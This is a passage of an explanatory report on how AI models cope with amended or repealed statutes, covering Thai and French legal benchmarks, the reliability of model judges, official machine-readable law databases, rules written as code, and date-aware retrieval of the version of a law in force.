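| What happened to the cited law | Cases | Average loss with the current text |
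|---|---|---|
| No change | 487 | 0.01 |
| Amended, wording only | 331 | 0.00 |
| Amended, rule changed | 428 | 0.45 |
| Repealed | 424 | 0.79 |

The loss therefore came from changes to the rule. Large edits to the wording caused no loss if the rule stayed the same, while a very small edit could cause one if it changed the rule. One amendment to the Bankruptcy Act, for example, replaced "the two preceding sections" with "Section 115". Good-faith buyers lost their protection against one ground for undoing a sale, which changed the answer.

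The figure for repealed law measures something slightly different. The current code has no text for a repealed section, so the models were given less information rather than a misleading rule.

Even when a rule had changed, using the current text instead of the text in force at the time lowered scores by less than half a point out of ten on average, partly because it seldom reversed the verdict. For amended law, the models agreed with the court in 57.6% of answers with the current text and 59.2% with the text in force at the time. Most of the loss was in the reasoning of answers that still reached the right verdict. The models also cited nearly the same sections with either text, so a test that checks only the verdict or the section number would miss most of the loss.

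The average also includes several weak models that could make little use of either text. Muse Glimmer 30B, the best of the 13, lost 0.45 points on amended law and 1.35 on repealed law. Stronger models generally lost more, probably because they make fuller use of the text they receive.

Searching the law in force on the date of the decision, instead of today's law, recovered 0.11 points on amended law and 0.47 points on repealed law. The index of historical law returned the sections the court had relied on only 48% of the time, compared with 40% for the index of current law.

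Together, the Thai and German results suggest that using the wrong version of a law often doesn't change the outcome of a real case, but does serious harm when the outcome depends on what changed in the law. The Thai experiment tests only models that read newer law for an older case, so it doesn't measure outdated answers from models that never learned of an amendment.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues also reviewed 53 legal benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Of these, 44 at least partly cite statutes in their reference answers, but only ten date every question and only nine identify the version of the statute. The researchers' conclusion that none grades a model on the version is too strong, because their list includes the tests by Prior, Huang and Li and their colleagues, which all do. It does hold for well-known benchmarks such as LegalBench and LawBench, which record no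 versions.

A benchmark without versions can itself become outdated. The same group's earlier Thai benchmark was based on the statutes of 2024. Two years later, 2.3% of its citations no longer matched current law, including one to the section on the minimum age for marriage. A model that gave the new rule would lose marks for it.

### Why a stated cutoff is a poor guide

Testing a model on legal changes made after its training cutoff requires knowing when its training data end. Prior and colleagues assumed that the data for both ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 ended before 1 November 2024. Pęzik and colleagues found mismatches between models' declared and measured cutoffs, so any such date is approximate.

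The declared cutoff for OpenAI's GPT-4o was October 2023, which matched both the measured cutoff and the one the model gave in its own answers. The dates were less consistent for other models. Google declared a cutoff of January 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model's answers were already far worse on material from June 2024. Google declared a cutoff of August 2024 for two sizes of its Gemma 3 model, but scores dropped on material from May 2024 for the larger one and January 2024 for the smaller one.

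These gaps have several causes. Developers train models in stages, and a later stage may add only a small amount of recent material. They also train models to decline questions about events after a certain date, which can hide knowledge a model has. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of questions about events after its last drop. A model's answer about its own cutoff also comes from its training, and may repeat statements in older documents about earlier models.

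These errors can bias a legal test in either direction. If a model's knowledge becomes thin well before its declared cutoff, it will also miss amendments from before that date, and a test limited to later ones will understate the problem. If the training data includes some newer texts, it may cover a few of the amendments that the test assumes are unknown to the model. News stories are only a rough guide, since the training data may cover an election but not a tenancy amendment from the same month.

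### When the judge is also a model

Most of these studies use one model to grade another, because hiring lawyers to mark thousands of essays is too expensive. Prior and colleagues checked their grading model against a legal expert on 192 answers. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.75 overall. It was 0.86 for outcomes but only 0.55 for whether an answer cited the right provisions. It was also lower for closed-book and web-search answers, at 0.59 to 0.64, than for answers with retrieved law, at 0.73 to 0.81. The figures for closed-book reasoning are therefore less certain than those for outcomes with retrieval, though grading errors are unlikely to explain such large differences.

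The judge may be out of date in the same way as the model it grades, and so miss its errors. Pęzik and colleagues warn that this could happen in their own test. A model asked when the boxer George Foreman died might reply that he was still alive, though he died on 21 March 2025. Their judge, a version of DeepSeek-V3 whose knowledge ended around July 2024 by their measurement, could give this reply a high score. A judge that had learned only the old section 574b could make the same mistake about the tenant's email.

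Giving the judging model a correct reference answer reduces this risk, but does not always remove it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with wrong ones and told judging models to grade by them. On questions about changing facts, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 97% to 64% when the replacement was a random name of the same type, and from 98% to 90% when it was a plausible one. GPT-5's accuracy fell by less than three percentage points in both cases. A new legal rule is usually a plausible replacement for the old one, so the smaller drops are probably more relevant to law. The results suggest that recent judging models are much better at following a reference that contradicts their training.

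AI judges can also trust the material they receive too much. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked four models to check whether answers cited internet technical standards that newer ones had replaced. With a complete record of replacements, the judges caught nearly every outdated citation. The researchers then deleted half the entries, so that the record wrongly listed 24 replaced standards as in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of those 24 when it had only extracts from the old and new documents, but one when it also had the faulty record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to nine. Technical standards are simpler than statutes, but legal databases have gaps too, and an AI judge that relies on one may approve citations to laws that the database fails to mark as superseded.

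Models that grade legal answers may also be too generous. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave every model's written answer in a Polish legal examination a higher mark than the human committee did, and largely overlooked legal and logical weaknesses that the committee had pointed out.

Human examiners can also be inconsistent. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), a study behind the Thai grading panel, three examiners gave the same answer 1, 7 and 8 points out of 10. The lowest mark was for omitting the decisive section. Three model judges gave the answer between 5.5 and 6, although at least two of them had identified the omission. A panel of models can therefore be more consistent than a panel of lawyers but lenient about a missing provision.

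### Models of late 2026

Developers have since released successors to the main commercial models in the German and Chinese tests. Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested 33 models, including several from the autumn of 2026, on 500 Thai cases that they keep private. The table gives some of these models' scores out of 10 as of 13 November 2026. The search tool covered only law in force on the day of the decision.

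| Model | From memory | With the search tool | With the court's sections supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 7.78 | 8.04 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.19 | 7.55 | 7.89 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.90 | 7.28 | 7.69 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 6.64 | 7.68 | 7.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.25 | 7.03 | 7.56 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.79 | 6.39 | 6.38 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.49 | 4.62 | 5.36 |

The best models can now recall a great deal of Thai law. Claude Fable 5.1 scored only 0.64 points lower from memory than when it was given the right sections, and that loss reflects every gap in its recall, not just its use of superseded law. Cheaper and open-weight models lost far more, so a user of Claude Haiku 5.5 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would be much less safe without a search tool than these headline results suggest.

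The best-performing models now almost never invent citations. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections from memory and invented none. Some of those sections may not have applied to the case, because the check only confirms that a section exists in a collection that includes old versions. A citation to a section that parliament repealed years before the events of the case would pass.

The results are less informative about outdated answers. The cases in the full set date from 1949 to 2026, so they mostly test knowledge of older law, and the models may have learned some of the published judgments during training. Other Claude models selected the cases and extracted the questions, and one served on the grading panel, which might favour models from the same developer.

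The Thai scores with the search tool show that the strongest models use search well when the index contains the right version of the law. The scores don't measure how often the same models would give the tenant the old rule if the amendment were newer than their training data and they could not search.

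## Official machine-readable law and rules written as code

A search that filters by date works only if someone has collected every version of each provision and recorded when it applied. For their Thai tests, Akarajaradwong and colleagues used a collection of 394,943 dated texts of 106,041 statute sections. Such a collection needs constant updating, since 55% of the 1,031 acts that Thailand's parliament has passed since 2002 amend or repeal an earlier one. Governments make these changes, so they are best placed to publish the results as data, but some do it far more completely than others.

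### What a program needs from the state

Article 219 of the French tax code sets the standard rate of corporate income tax. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) lists its recent values: 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% since 2022. The article number never changed, so a citation to "article 219" doesn't identify a rate. A program needs a permanent identifier for the article, a separate one for each version, and each version's start and end dates. It also needs links to the amending acts, so that someone can check the changes, and a statement of which text prevails if two copies differ.

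Library cataloguers had already solved part of this problem by distinguishing a work such as *Hamlet* from a particular text of it, and that text from a printed edition. The National Archives, which runs the UK's official legislation site, legislation.gov.uk, applies the same scheme to statutes. The act is the work, each dated wording is a version, and each version comes in several file formats.

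One of those formats is Akoma Ntoso, an international standard that grew out of a United Nations project for African parliaments. It labels the parts of a legal document in XML, a general format for structured text, so software can distinguish headings, definitions and cross-references. It can also record the dates on which a passage starts and stops applying.

The European Legislation Identifier (ELI), which EU governments agreed on in 2012, is a voluntary standard, mainly for giving laws stable web addresses. A country that adopts it builds each address from elements such as the type of act, its year and its number, and describes the law in a vocabulary shared with other countries. Germany's federal gazette has ELI addresses, while legislation.gov.uk has its own scheme. MateMatic's *gb-eli-mcp*, the documentation for a tool that connects AI models to legislation.gov.uk, reports that a test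 request for an ELI address there failed.

United States Legislative Markup (USLM) is an XML format for American federal law. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel, part of the House of Representatives, uses it for the US Code, the official compilation of federal statutes by subject. USLM gives every title, section and subsection an identifier.

Standards of this kind make dates and links readable by software, but editors still have to enter each change correctly and on time.

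### From an amending act to the consolidated text

Employees in the UK pay National Insurance contributions, which fund the state pension and some other benefits. Section 8 of the Social Security Contributions and Benefits Act 1992 sets the main rate, which was 12% in 2023. The *National Insurance Contributions (Reduction in Rates) Act 2023*, which became law on 18 December 2023, contains an instruction to replace "12 per cent" in section 8 with "10%".

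Editors then have to turn the instruction into a new text. infolaw's *Bringing the statute book up to date* describes how editors at The National Archives mark up the new act, enter its effects on other laws in a table, research when each effect begins, and create a new version of every provision it changes. The old wording of *Social Security Contributions and Benefits Act 1992, Section 8* now has a start date of 6 April 2016 and an end date of 6 January 2024. The start date is when an unrelated deletion in another subsection took effect, although the 12% rate dates from 2011.

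According to a note to the 2023 amending act, its first section came into force at Royal Assent, on 18 December. But a subsection delays the amendments until 6 January 2024, so software that relied on the note would apply the new rate 19 days early.

According to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, editors typically need four to eight weeks to list a new act's effects as outstanding changes. They aim to update the text itself within three months of a change taking effect, and usually do it much sooner. The National Insurance cut took effect less than three weeks after the act became law. At the typical pace, the site would not have shown the new rate or a warning about it until mid-January, although editors may well handle such a prominent change faster.

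Copying the page can introduce further errors. The marker for footnote F2 comes directly before the rate, so the plain text of the old version reads "F212] per cent". After a second cut in April 2024, the copied text of section 8 reads "F28%". A poorly written scraper could store the rates as 212% and 28% instead of 12% and 8%. The XML version avoids this by keeping the marker and the figure separate.

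Even a perfect consolidated text can give the wrong rate. The *Health and Social Care Levy Act 2021* raised the main rate to 13.25% for the tax year 2022–23 by providing that section 8 was to have effect "as if" it contained the higher figure. When Parliament repealed the levy, a provision of the repealing act, *Repeal of the Health and Social Care Levy Act 2021*, kept the higher rate only for earnings paid before 6 November 2022. The wording of section 8 remained "12 per cent" throughout, so a program that fetches the text in force on 1 September 2022 will find 12%, although employers had to deduct 13.25%.

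The *Glossary* for the site's data calls this a non-textual amendment. Editors can record one only in a note, which a program might not read. The equivalent section for Northern Ireland, in *Part I Contributions* (2023), has a note about the 2022–23 rate, but the page for the British section does not.

Parliament can also cancel an amendment before it takes effect. The 2023 act would have cut the main rate for self-employed people from 9% to 8% in April 2024, as the tax authority, HMRC, explains in *NIM01625*. A second act, under the heading *Reduction in rates*, replaced 9% with 6% and provided that the earlier cut "is to be treated as never having had effect". A program that applied both acts in the order Parliament passed them would already have changed 9% to 8%, so it would find no "9 per cent" to replace.

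### What four governments publish

The British site was once far behind in applying changes to the law. According to infolaw, its editors could apply about 10,000 changes a year when Parliament might make 15,000. The National Archives built better tools and trained outside editors. ODI's *Improving the UK digital statute book through collaborative maintenance* reports that outsiders did 51% of the updating in 2015/16. Infolaw says editors later applied more than 70,000 amendments in one year.

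As of June 2026, the site keeps all acts up to date, as well as UK regulations (statutory instruments) from 2014 onwards. Its coverage of older regulations is patchy, and some revoked ones may have no past versions. For most acts passed before 1991, the version history starts on 1 February 1991.

Each page shows how current it is. The page for the *Perjury Act 1911*, for example, includes every change that the editors knew had taken effect by 10 August 2026. The site's data files also list known changes that the editors have not yet made to the text, as its page on *Limitations* explains. A program can read that list and warn the user.

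The British government has also used this data to build Lex, a service for AI systems. UKAuthority's *i.Ai develops Lex tool for legislative drafting* reports that the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence created Lex with the National Archives and two legal departments, to help people who draft legislation. In May 2025, *i.AI builds knowledge graph of UK legislation* (Say, 2025) described an addition that maps how laws refer to and amend one another. Chatbots can now search Lex directly through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools. The government still labels Lex experimental and advises developers not to depend on it in finished products. Some of its older texts are unchecked transcriptions that a language model made from scanned documents.

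France's official service, Légifrance, offers longer histories. One type of request returns every version of an article, each with an identifier, dates and a status, such as repealed or not yet in force. Cymbler and colleagues used it to collect 32,436 versions of articles on tax, the earliest from 1938 and the latest due to take effect in 2031. The article on tax-exempt income has 94 versions. But a simpler type of request returns only the current version. The articles omit some amounts that rise with inflation, which the administration publishes separately.

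Congress has enacted about half of the US Code's 53 titles as law in their own right. The wording of these "positive-law titles" is authoritative. The other titles, including the tax title, are only presumptive evidence of the law. If they differ from the acts Congress passed, the acts prevail.

This distinction decided *United States National Bank of Oregon v. Independent Insurance Agents of America* (1993). In 1916 Congress had allowed national banks in small towns to sell insurance. The Code's editors dropped the provision in 1952 because they believed Congress had repealed it in 1918. The Supreme Court held that Congress had not repealed it, so the official compilation had omitted a valid law for four decades.

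The US Code also lags behind Congress, because its editors have to decide where each new provision belongs. They post updated releases online during the year, each labeled with the number of the latest act it covers. A release may leave out an earlier, longer act that the editors have not finished processing, so a program has to read the list of exceptions as well as the act number.

Germany has the largest gap of the four. Prior and colleagues found no public, legally authoritative database of past consolidated statutes in machine-readable form. They took their dated texts from buzer.de, a private site with unofficial versions. The justice ministry's free website gives the current consolidated wording, and the gazette gives the official amending instructions. A developer who wants an official source for the auditor liability cap of March 2020 has to work backwards from those instructions.

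### Writing the rule itself as a program

A dated text still leaves the user to work out what the rule requires. In an approach called rules as code, officials or outside programmers write the rule as a program that produces the result. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) traces the practice to New Zealand's Better Rules programme of 2018. That same year, Denmark began requiring new legislation to be suitable for digital administration.

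OpenFisca, an open-source platform for tax and benefit rules, keeps formulas apart from the amounts and rates they use. OpenFisca's *Parameters* explains how to store each value with its start date and a legal reference. In that layout, the National Insurance cut takes two entries:

```
description: Main employee rate
values:
  2011-04-06:
    value: 0.12
    reference: National Insurance Contributions Act 2011
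  2024-01-06:
    value: 0.10
    reference: NIC (Reduction in Rates) Act 2023
```

The formula needs two weekly thresholds, which *National Insurance Rates and Earnings Limits 2023 to 2024* (2023) puts at £242 and £967. An employee pays nothing on the first £242, the main rate on earnings between the thresholds, and 2% on anything above £967. For weekly earnings *E* of more than £242 and a main rate *r*, the contribution is

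*r* × (min(*E*, 967) − 242) + 0.02 × max(*E* − 967, 0)

The program uses the last value of *r* set on or before the date of payment. An employee who earns £600 a week pays the main rate on £358. If the employer pays on 5 January 2024, the rate is 12% and the contribution is £42.96. A week later, the same formula uses a rate of 10% and gives £35.80. The main rate is now 8%, according to LITRG, a British tax charity. A calculator that stored only this rate would give £28.64 for both payments.

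These two entries are wrong for part of 2022, when the rate was 13.25%. HMRC's *NIM01208* gives the full sequence of rates, so a programmer can use it to add 13.25% from 6 April 2022 and 12% again from 6 November. The coded history then contains a rate that never appeared in the text of section 8. HMRC also notes that a different rule applied to company directors in 2023–24, so the formula needs an exception for them.

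Catala, a programming language designed for statutes, handles exceptions differently, using what *OpenExempt* (2026) calls prioritised default logic. A programmer writes a general rule, then attaches exceptions that override it when their conditions hold. The general rule here would be 12%, with an exception of 13.25% for earnings paid between 6 April and 5 November 2022. If two exceptions apply and neither has priority, the program reports a conflict instead of choosing one. Each piece of code sits beside the legal text it implements, and a lawyer and a programmer normally write the code together, as *Machina Pauliana* (2026) explains. The French tax administration has used Catala for parts of its tax law.

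### The dispute over official code

The main argument for official code is that private companies and public agencies already turn statutes into software, each using its own interpretation. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has therefore urged governments to publish an official coded version alongside the text. Much can depend on the interpretation. Italian electoral law, for example, doesn't fully determine how to count votes and allocate seats. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) applied different permissible methods to the 2022 general election results and found that they gave seats to different people.

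Code is also easier to test than prose. Catala's developers wrote France's family benefit rules as code and compared the results with existing software. Two papers report that this exposed an error in an existing program, but they differ on which one. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reports that the Catala program matched the official simulator and revealed a rule missing from OpenFisca. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that the error was in the benefit agency's own production software.

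Critics object that programmers settle questions that belong to legislatures and courts. For example, section 121 of the US tax code exempts some gains from selling a home. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) points out that the section's main rule has two possible readings, and that the Catala version adopts one by assuming what the drafters intended. Coding French housing benefits required many smaller choices of this kind. Researchers found them through legal analysis and interviews, because comparing the outputs of two programs doesn't reveal a choice that both make.

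Supporters can reply that ordinary government software makes the same choices out of public view, and that publishing the code at least lets others object. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) offers a way to find disagreements by comparing several codings of one law and generating borderline cases on which they give different results. The Korean study of executable rules goes further by checking its rules against independent records of real outcomes, across several versions of the law. These methods can show that a reading of the law is contested or that officials have followed it, but they don't give a programmer authority to choose that reading. Who has that authority is a question about who controls a deployed system.

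Much of the law is also hard to write as code. A program could check that the German tenant objected by email and on time, but it could not calculate whether moving out would be a particular hardship. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) argues that courts need some ambiguity to apply the law properly to individual cases. *The Legislative Recipe* (2021) notes that OpenFisca concentrates on legislation that works like arithmetic, and criticises the OECD's report for not separating such laws from others.

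One response is to code only the structure of a rule and leave the judgement outside the code. *Machina Pauliana* does this for a Dutch legal action that lets creditors undo harmful transactions by an insolvent debtor. The researchers wrote the rule by hand in Catala, and a language model that reads earlier cases answers its open questions. The program can ensure that no condition is skipped, but its result is only as good as the model's judgement on each one. The objection is much weaker for tax rates and benefit amounts, where the conditions are mostly dates and numbers.

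Code can also fail to match the law, either because a legislature amends the statute and nobody updates the program, or because the programmer never covered part of the law. PolicyEngine's *2025 reforms*, the documentation for a model of British taxes and benefits, lists several such gaps, including a 2% property tax surcharge on buyers who live abroad. Catala's layout makes a mismatch easier to spot, but someone still has to check for it. Governments could reduce the risk by publishing both versions on the same day with a shared set of test cases, and by stating that the text prevails if they differ.

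Language models could make the updating cheaper. *Closing the Loop* cites an experiment in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala and 88.8% of the results were syntactically valid. Syntactic validity means only that the code followed the rules of the language, so a program that still charged the old 12% rate on 12 January 2024 would pass the same check.

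## Retrieving the right version of a rule

Even after a government or publisher has dated every version of a statute, a program still has to pick the version that applies to a question. Suppose a French company asks for the standard rate of corporate income tax for the financial year it began on 1 January 2020. Article 219 of the tax code lowered the rate in steps from 33⅓% in 2018 to 25% in 2022, and the rate for the company's 2020 financial year was 28%. An answer based on the current text would understate the tax on a profit of €1 million by €30,000.

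### Why similarity search is not enough

Most retrieval systems convert each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and return the passages whose embeddings are closest to that of the question. This works well for finding article 219 among thousands of articles on other subjects, but helps little in choosing between its 2020 and 2022 versions, which share a number, a subject and nearly all their words. Cymbler and colleagues point out that the embeddings of successive versions are usually each other's nearest neighbours, because an annual finance act may change only one figure.

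*TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured this overlap. A language model generated 12,000 Korean questions about successive versions of laws, university rules, company policies and terms of service. The average similarity between competing versions was 0.61 for laws and up to 0.73 for the other documents. It was about 0.35 in four of five older test sets on changing facts.

Adding the date to the search query made the results worse. An ordinary word-matching search scored 0.209 without the date and 0.149 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards placing the right document near the top of the first five results. The score probably fell because a date matches any document that mentions it. For example, a search for the rule in force in 2020 could match an amendment passed that year that took effect in 2021.

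Some collections store a complete copy of a code after every amendment, so unchanged articles appear many times. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026), a critique of legal retrieval by a researcher at Brazil's Federal Senate, notes that these copies can crowd other articles out of the results.

### From the question to a checked citation

Before comparing meanings, a date-aware system extracts the as-of date from the question, which is the date for which the user wants to know the law. Prior and colleagues did this with a fixed text pattern. Fan and colleagues used a language model, which turns "2020" into the range from 1 January to 31 December 2020 and also extracts article numbers and legal terms. Either method can find the wrong date. For example, the French corporate tax rate depends on the day the financial year opened, so a company whose year ran from 1 July 2019 to 30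 June 2020 owes tax at the 2019 rate of 31%. A program that extracted the closing date would retrieve the 2020 rate of 28% instead.

The system then removes every version that was not in force. If the question gives a range from *a* to *b* instead of a single day, a version that starts on *s* and ends on *e* stays in the search when

*s* ≤ *b* and *e* > *a*

Several versions of one rule can pass this test. The main National Insurance rate for British employees changed in January 2024 and again in April, so three versions match a question about "2024".

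Next, the system ranks the remaining articles by relevance. Fan and colleagues combine three rankings: exact keyword matches, embeddings, and BM25, a standard word-matching formula that gives more weight to rare words. These methods produce scores on different scales, so the system uses only each article's rank *r*:

score = 3/(60 + *r*<sub>keyword</sub>) + 2/(60 + *r*<sub>embedding</sub>) + 1/(60 + *r*<sub>BM25</sub>)

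An article that comes first for keywords, fourth for embeddings and tenth for BM25 scores 0.0947. One that comes fifth for keywords and first for the other two scores 0.0953, so it ranks higher. The constant 60 shrinks the difference between first and fifth place, so an article does best by ranking fairly well on all three lists.

The program then gives the model the top articles with their dates. Cymbler and colleagues first limited each article to 6,000 characters, which cut off the relevant figure in a few long articles. Supplying whole articles also made the answers worse, so they settled on 8,000 characters per article, taken from its start and the passages closest to the question.

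If the filter fails, the model can still use the dates to reject a rule from the wrong period. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a couple wrote a will by hand in 2001, had a notary certify a different one in 2002, and recorded a third on audio in 2004, the year they both died. Under the inheritance law of the time, a recording could not override a notarised will. Under China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, the latest will prevails. The model searched for "2004 notarized will", but the results still included the Civil Code article, labelled with its 2021 start date. The model correctly applied the old law, though it had already learned of the reform from an earlier web search.

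Finally, a program can check the version cited as well as the article number. It should confirm that the system retrieved that version, that the version was in force on the as-of date, and that any quoted figure appears in its text. None of this requires a second language model. Many tools for evaluating retrieval systems check only whether an answer agrees with the retrieved text, but as de Martim points out, an answer can agree perfectly with the wrong version.

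### How strictly to apply the dates

Prior and colleagues treat validity as a hard constraint, so a version outside its interval never reaches the model. In the tests by Nam and colleagues, however, a hard filter lowered the word-matching search's score from 0.209 to 0.168. Their own method, TimelyRAG, keeps every candidate and gives it a time score. This score is highest if the question's date falls within the version's interval, and it declines with the distance to the nearest end of the interval. The final score is

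(1 − α) × similarity + α × time score

where α is larger for questions that state a precise date. This method scored 0.282.

The filter's poor result was probably due more to faulty dates than to filtering itself. When Nam and colleagues supplied the correct dates, a filter scored 0.332, better than TimelyRAG. A statute database with official start and end dates is closer to that situation than their generated documents are. Weighting by distance in time is also risky in law, because a version that expired the day before the event loses almost none of its score. The British rate of 12% ended on 5 January 2024, so for a payment on 6 January the old and new versions would have nearly the same time score.

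### What FiscalQA Pro measured

Cymbler and colleagues used their collection of 32,436 versions of French tax articles to build FiscalQA Pro, a benchmark with 209 scored questions on 33 articles. Each question asks for a figure that applied at a stated time between 1989 and 2025. Most concern obscure allowances and thresholds, because models tend to have memorized well-known figures such as the corporate tax rate. An answer is correct only if it gives both the article number and the exact figure. A program checks both by pattern matching, which avoids relying on a model judge that might be biased toward the current figure.

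Eleven models answered questions in four settings: from memory, with the current text of the right article, with the right version of that article, and with a full search system that had to find both the article and the version. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models and the average for all eleven.

| Model | From memory | Current text | Right version supplied | Full search |
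|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0 | 8.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.4 | 0.5 | 99.0 | 98.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0 | 0.5 | 99.5 | 95.2 |
| Average of all eleven | 3.0 | 2.7 | 99.1 | 98.3 |

The two averages are low largely because of how Cymbler and colleagues chose the questions. They asked the models each candidate question four times without any documents and dropped it if any model gave the right figure. They also dropped questions whose answer still appeared in the current text, with one exception. The 3.0% is therefore not an estimate of how often models know French tax law, and the 2.7% mostly confirms that a model can't find a figure in a text that doesn't contain it.

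Comparing the second and third settings is more informative, because only the version of the article changes. The average rises from 2.7% to 99.1%. Models sometimes ignore retrieved text that conflicts with what they have learned, but here they nearly always reported the old figure. Even Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small open model that recalled none of the answers, could read them from the right version.

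Having to find the article as well lowered scores by only 0.8 points on average. The search system retrieved five articles per question, and the right version was among them 99% of the time. The search was easier because 84% of the questions contain the article number, though a tax lawyer's question often would too.

The 98.3% comes from a narrow task. Each question gives one date and has one figure as its answer, and none requires the model to compare two versions or work out which date matters. On the German case questions, where models had to apply the law to a dispute, models using date-filtered retrieval got full marks for reasoning only about half the time at best. Two of the three researchers also work for Talia, a company in Paris. The full search system is proprietary, so other researchers can check its recorded answers but cannot rerun it.

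### Training a model to search by date

A date filter works only if the model includes the date in its search. The ranking formula above comes from LegalSearch-R1, in which Fan and colleagues trained a small model, a version of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights, to choose what to look up. The model can search the web, read web pages and search the dated texts of 16 Chinese statutes.

Fan and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted each question eight times and training made its more successful attempts more likely. Of the 3,584 training questions, 2,104 included a year. An attempt earned 1 point if the answer was correct and in the required format, and 0 otherwise. The reward did not directly depend on dates, but searching for the wrong year often leads to a wrong answer. An additional term strengthened the training signal where the model was unsure how to continue,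 for example when deciding whether to include a date.

During training, the number of LegalSearch-R1's searches that included a date rose from about 100 to more than 250. On two sets of test questions, it made 502 and 537 such searches, compared with 97 to 227 for other search agents built on the same model. Fan and colleagues attribute the whole difference to the training. The description of the statute search tool may also have helped, because it gives "2015 intentional homicide" as a sample query.

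LegalSearch-R1's biggest gain was on a test that requires the exact wording of an article at a given time, such as article 46 of the Criminal Procedure Law in March 2004. It scored 96.7 on a 100-point measure of textual overlap. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model answering without search, scored 63.3, and the best of the other search agents scored 54.0.

LegalSearch-R1 averaged 55.9 over seven legal tasks, compared with 50.6 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 39.2 for the best other agent. Without the recitation test, the averages for LegalSearch-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are nearly the same, at 49.1 and 48.4. Matching a far larger model is a good result, but the dated search evidently helps much more with finding old wording than with applying it. For example, both models predicted prison terms correctly only 13% of the time.

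The recitation test covers 13 versions of Chinese criminal and procedural statutes from 2000 to 2025, so it also shows how a model's memory varies with the age of the law. All the models that Fan and colleagues compared from memory did best on wording from 2021 and 2022, which the researchers describe as close to the models' training cutoffs, and worse on both older and newer versions. Missing training data can explain the decline on newer law. The decline on older law may come from the recency bias that Huang and colleagues found, or older wording may be rarer in the training data. In either case, a model needs retrieval for older versions of the law as well as for recent amendments.

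### Statutes as a graph

The collections behind FiscalQA Pro and LegalSearch-R1 are essentially lists of dated articles. An alternative is a temporal knowledge graph, a network of linked records that also shows how they change over time. *Graph RAG for Legal Norms* (de Martim, 2025) uses separate records for a statute, each of its parts and each dated wording of a part.

The links supply information that a list lacks. Some connect a fragment to the text above it. For example, item VI(b) of article 150 of Brazil's constitution only names religious bodies and their charities. The rule that the government may not tax them comes from the article's opening words and item VI. Other links connect each wording to the act that produced it. Constitutional Amendment 26, for example, is linked to the wording that added housing to the list of social rights in 2000. A program can use this link to answer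 a question about the law "before Amendment 26", even though the question contains no date.

De Martim compares four ways to represent legal change:

| Design | What it stores | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots | A full copy of the law after each change | Repeats unchanged text and doesn't link a change to the act behind it |
| Dated links | Start and end dates for each relation | Doesn't by itself identify the act that started or ended it |
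| Event records | Each amendment, repeal or ruling, linked to what it changed | Legal databases rarely use it |
| Two time axes | Dates of legal effect and dates of recording | Few systems combine it with event records |

De Martim recommends combining the last two designs. The model also needs a safe way to search the graph. If it writes its own database queries, it may leave out the date condition, and the query will return repealed text without an error. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (De Martim, 2025) therefore specifies a fixed set of functions, including one that returns the version of a provision valid on a given date. The model chooses which functions to use and writes the answer, while ordinary code selects the version. The same request to the same database always returns the same text, but the model can still request the wrong provision or date.

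De Martim's papers describe designs and worked examples but do not measure accuracy. The FiscalQA Pro results suggest that a graph is unnecessary for looking up a single figure. A graph may be more useful when the answer depends on a definition, an exception or a transitional clause elsewhere in the law. Legal experts would have to check and maintain the graph's links, which is expensive.

### When a rule was valid and when the database recorded it

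A database can keep two kinds of dates for a rule. Valid time is the period in which the rule has legal effect. Transaction time is the period in which the database lists that information as correct. The two differ whenever editors enter a change late, correct a mistake or record a retroactive law.

The main National Insurance rate fell from 12% to 10% on 6 January 2024. Suppose the editors of a database entered the change on 20 January. With both time axes, the database would then contain three records:

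| Rate in the text | Valid time | Transaction time |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | From 6 April 2011, no end date | Until 20 January 2024 |
| 12% | 6 April 2011 to 6 January 2024 | From 20 January 2024 |
| 10% | From 6 January 2024, no end date | From 20 January 2024 |

A payroll program that looked up the rate on 10 January would have found 12%, but anyone who now looks up the rate for that date will find 10%. The database also keeps the first record, so an employer can find out why the program deducted too much. A database with only valid time would have overwritten that record.

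Each search therefore needs two dates: the date *d* for which the user wants the law, and the date *k* on which the database contained the information. A record matches if

*v*<sub>1</sub> ≤ *d* < *v*<sub>2</sub> and *t*<sub>1</sub> ≤ *k* < *t*<sub>2</sub>

where the *v* dates mark its valid time and the *t* dates its transaction time. For most legal questions *k* is today. To reconstruct past advice, *k* is the day on which someone gave it.

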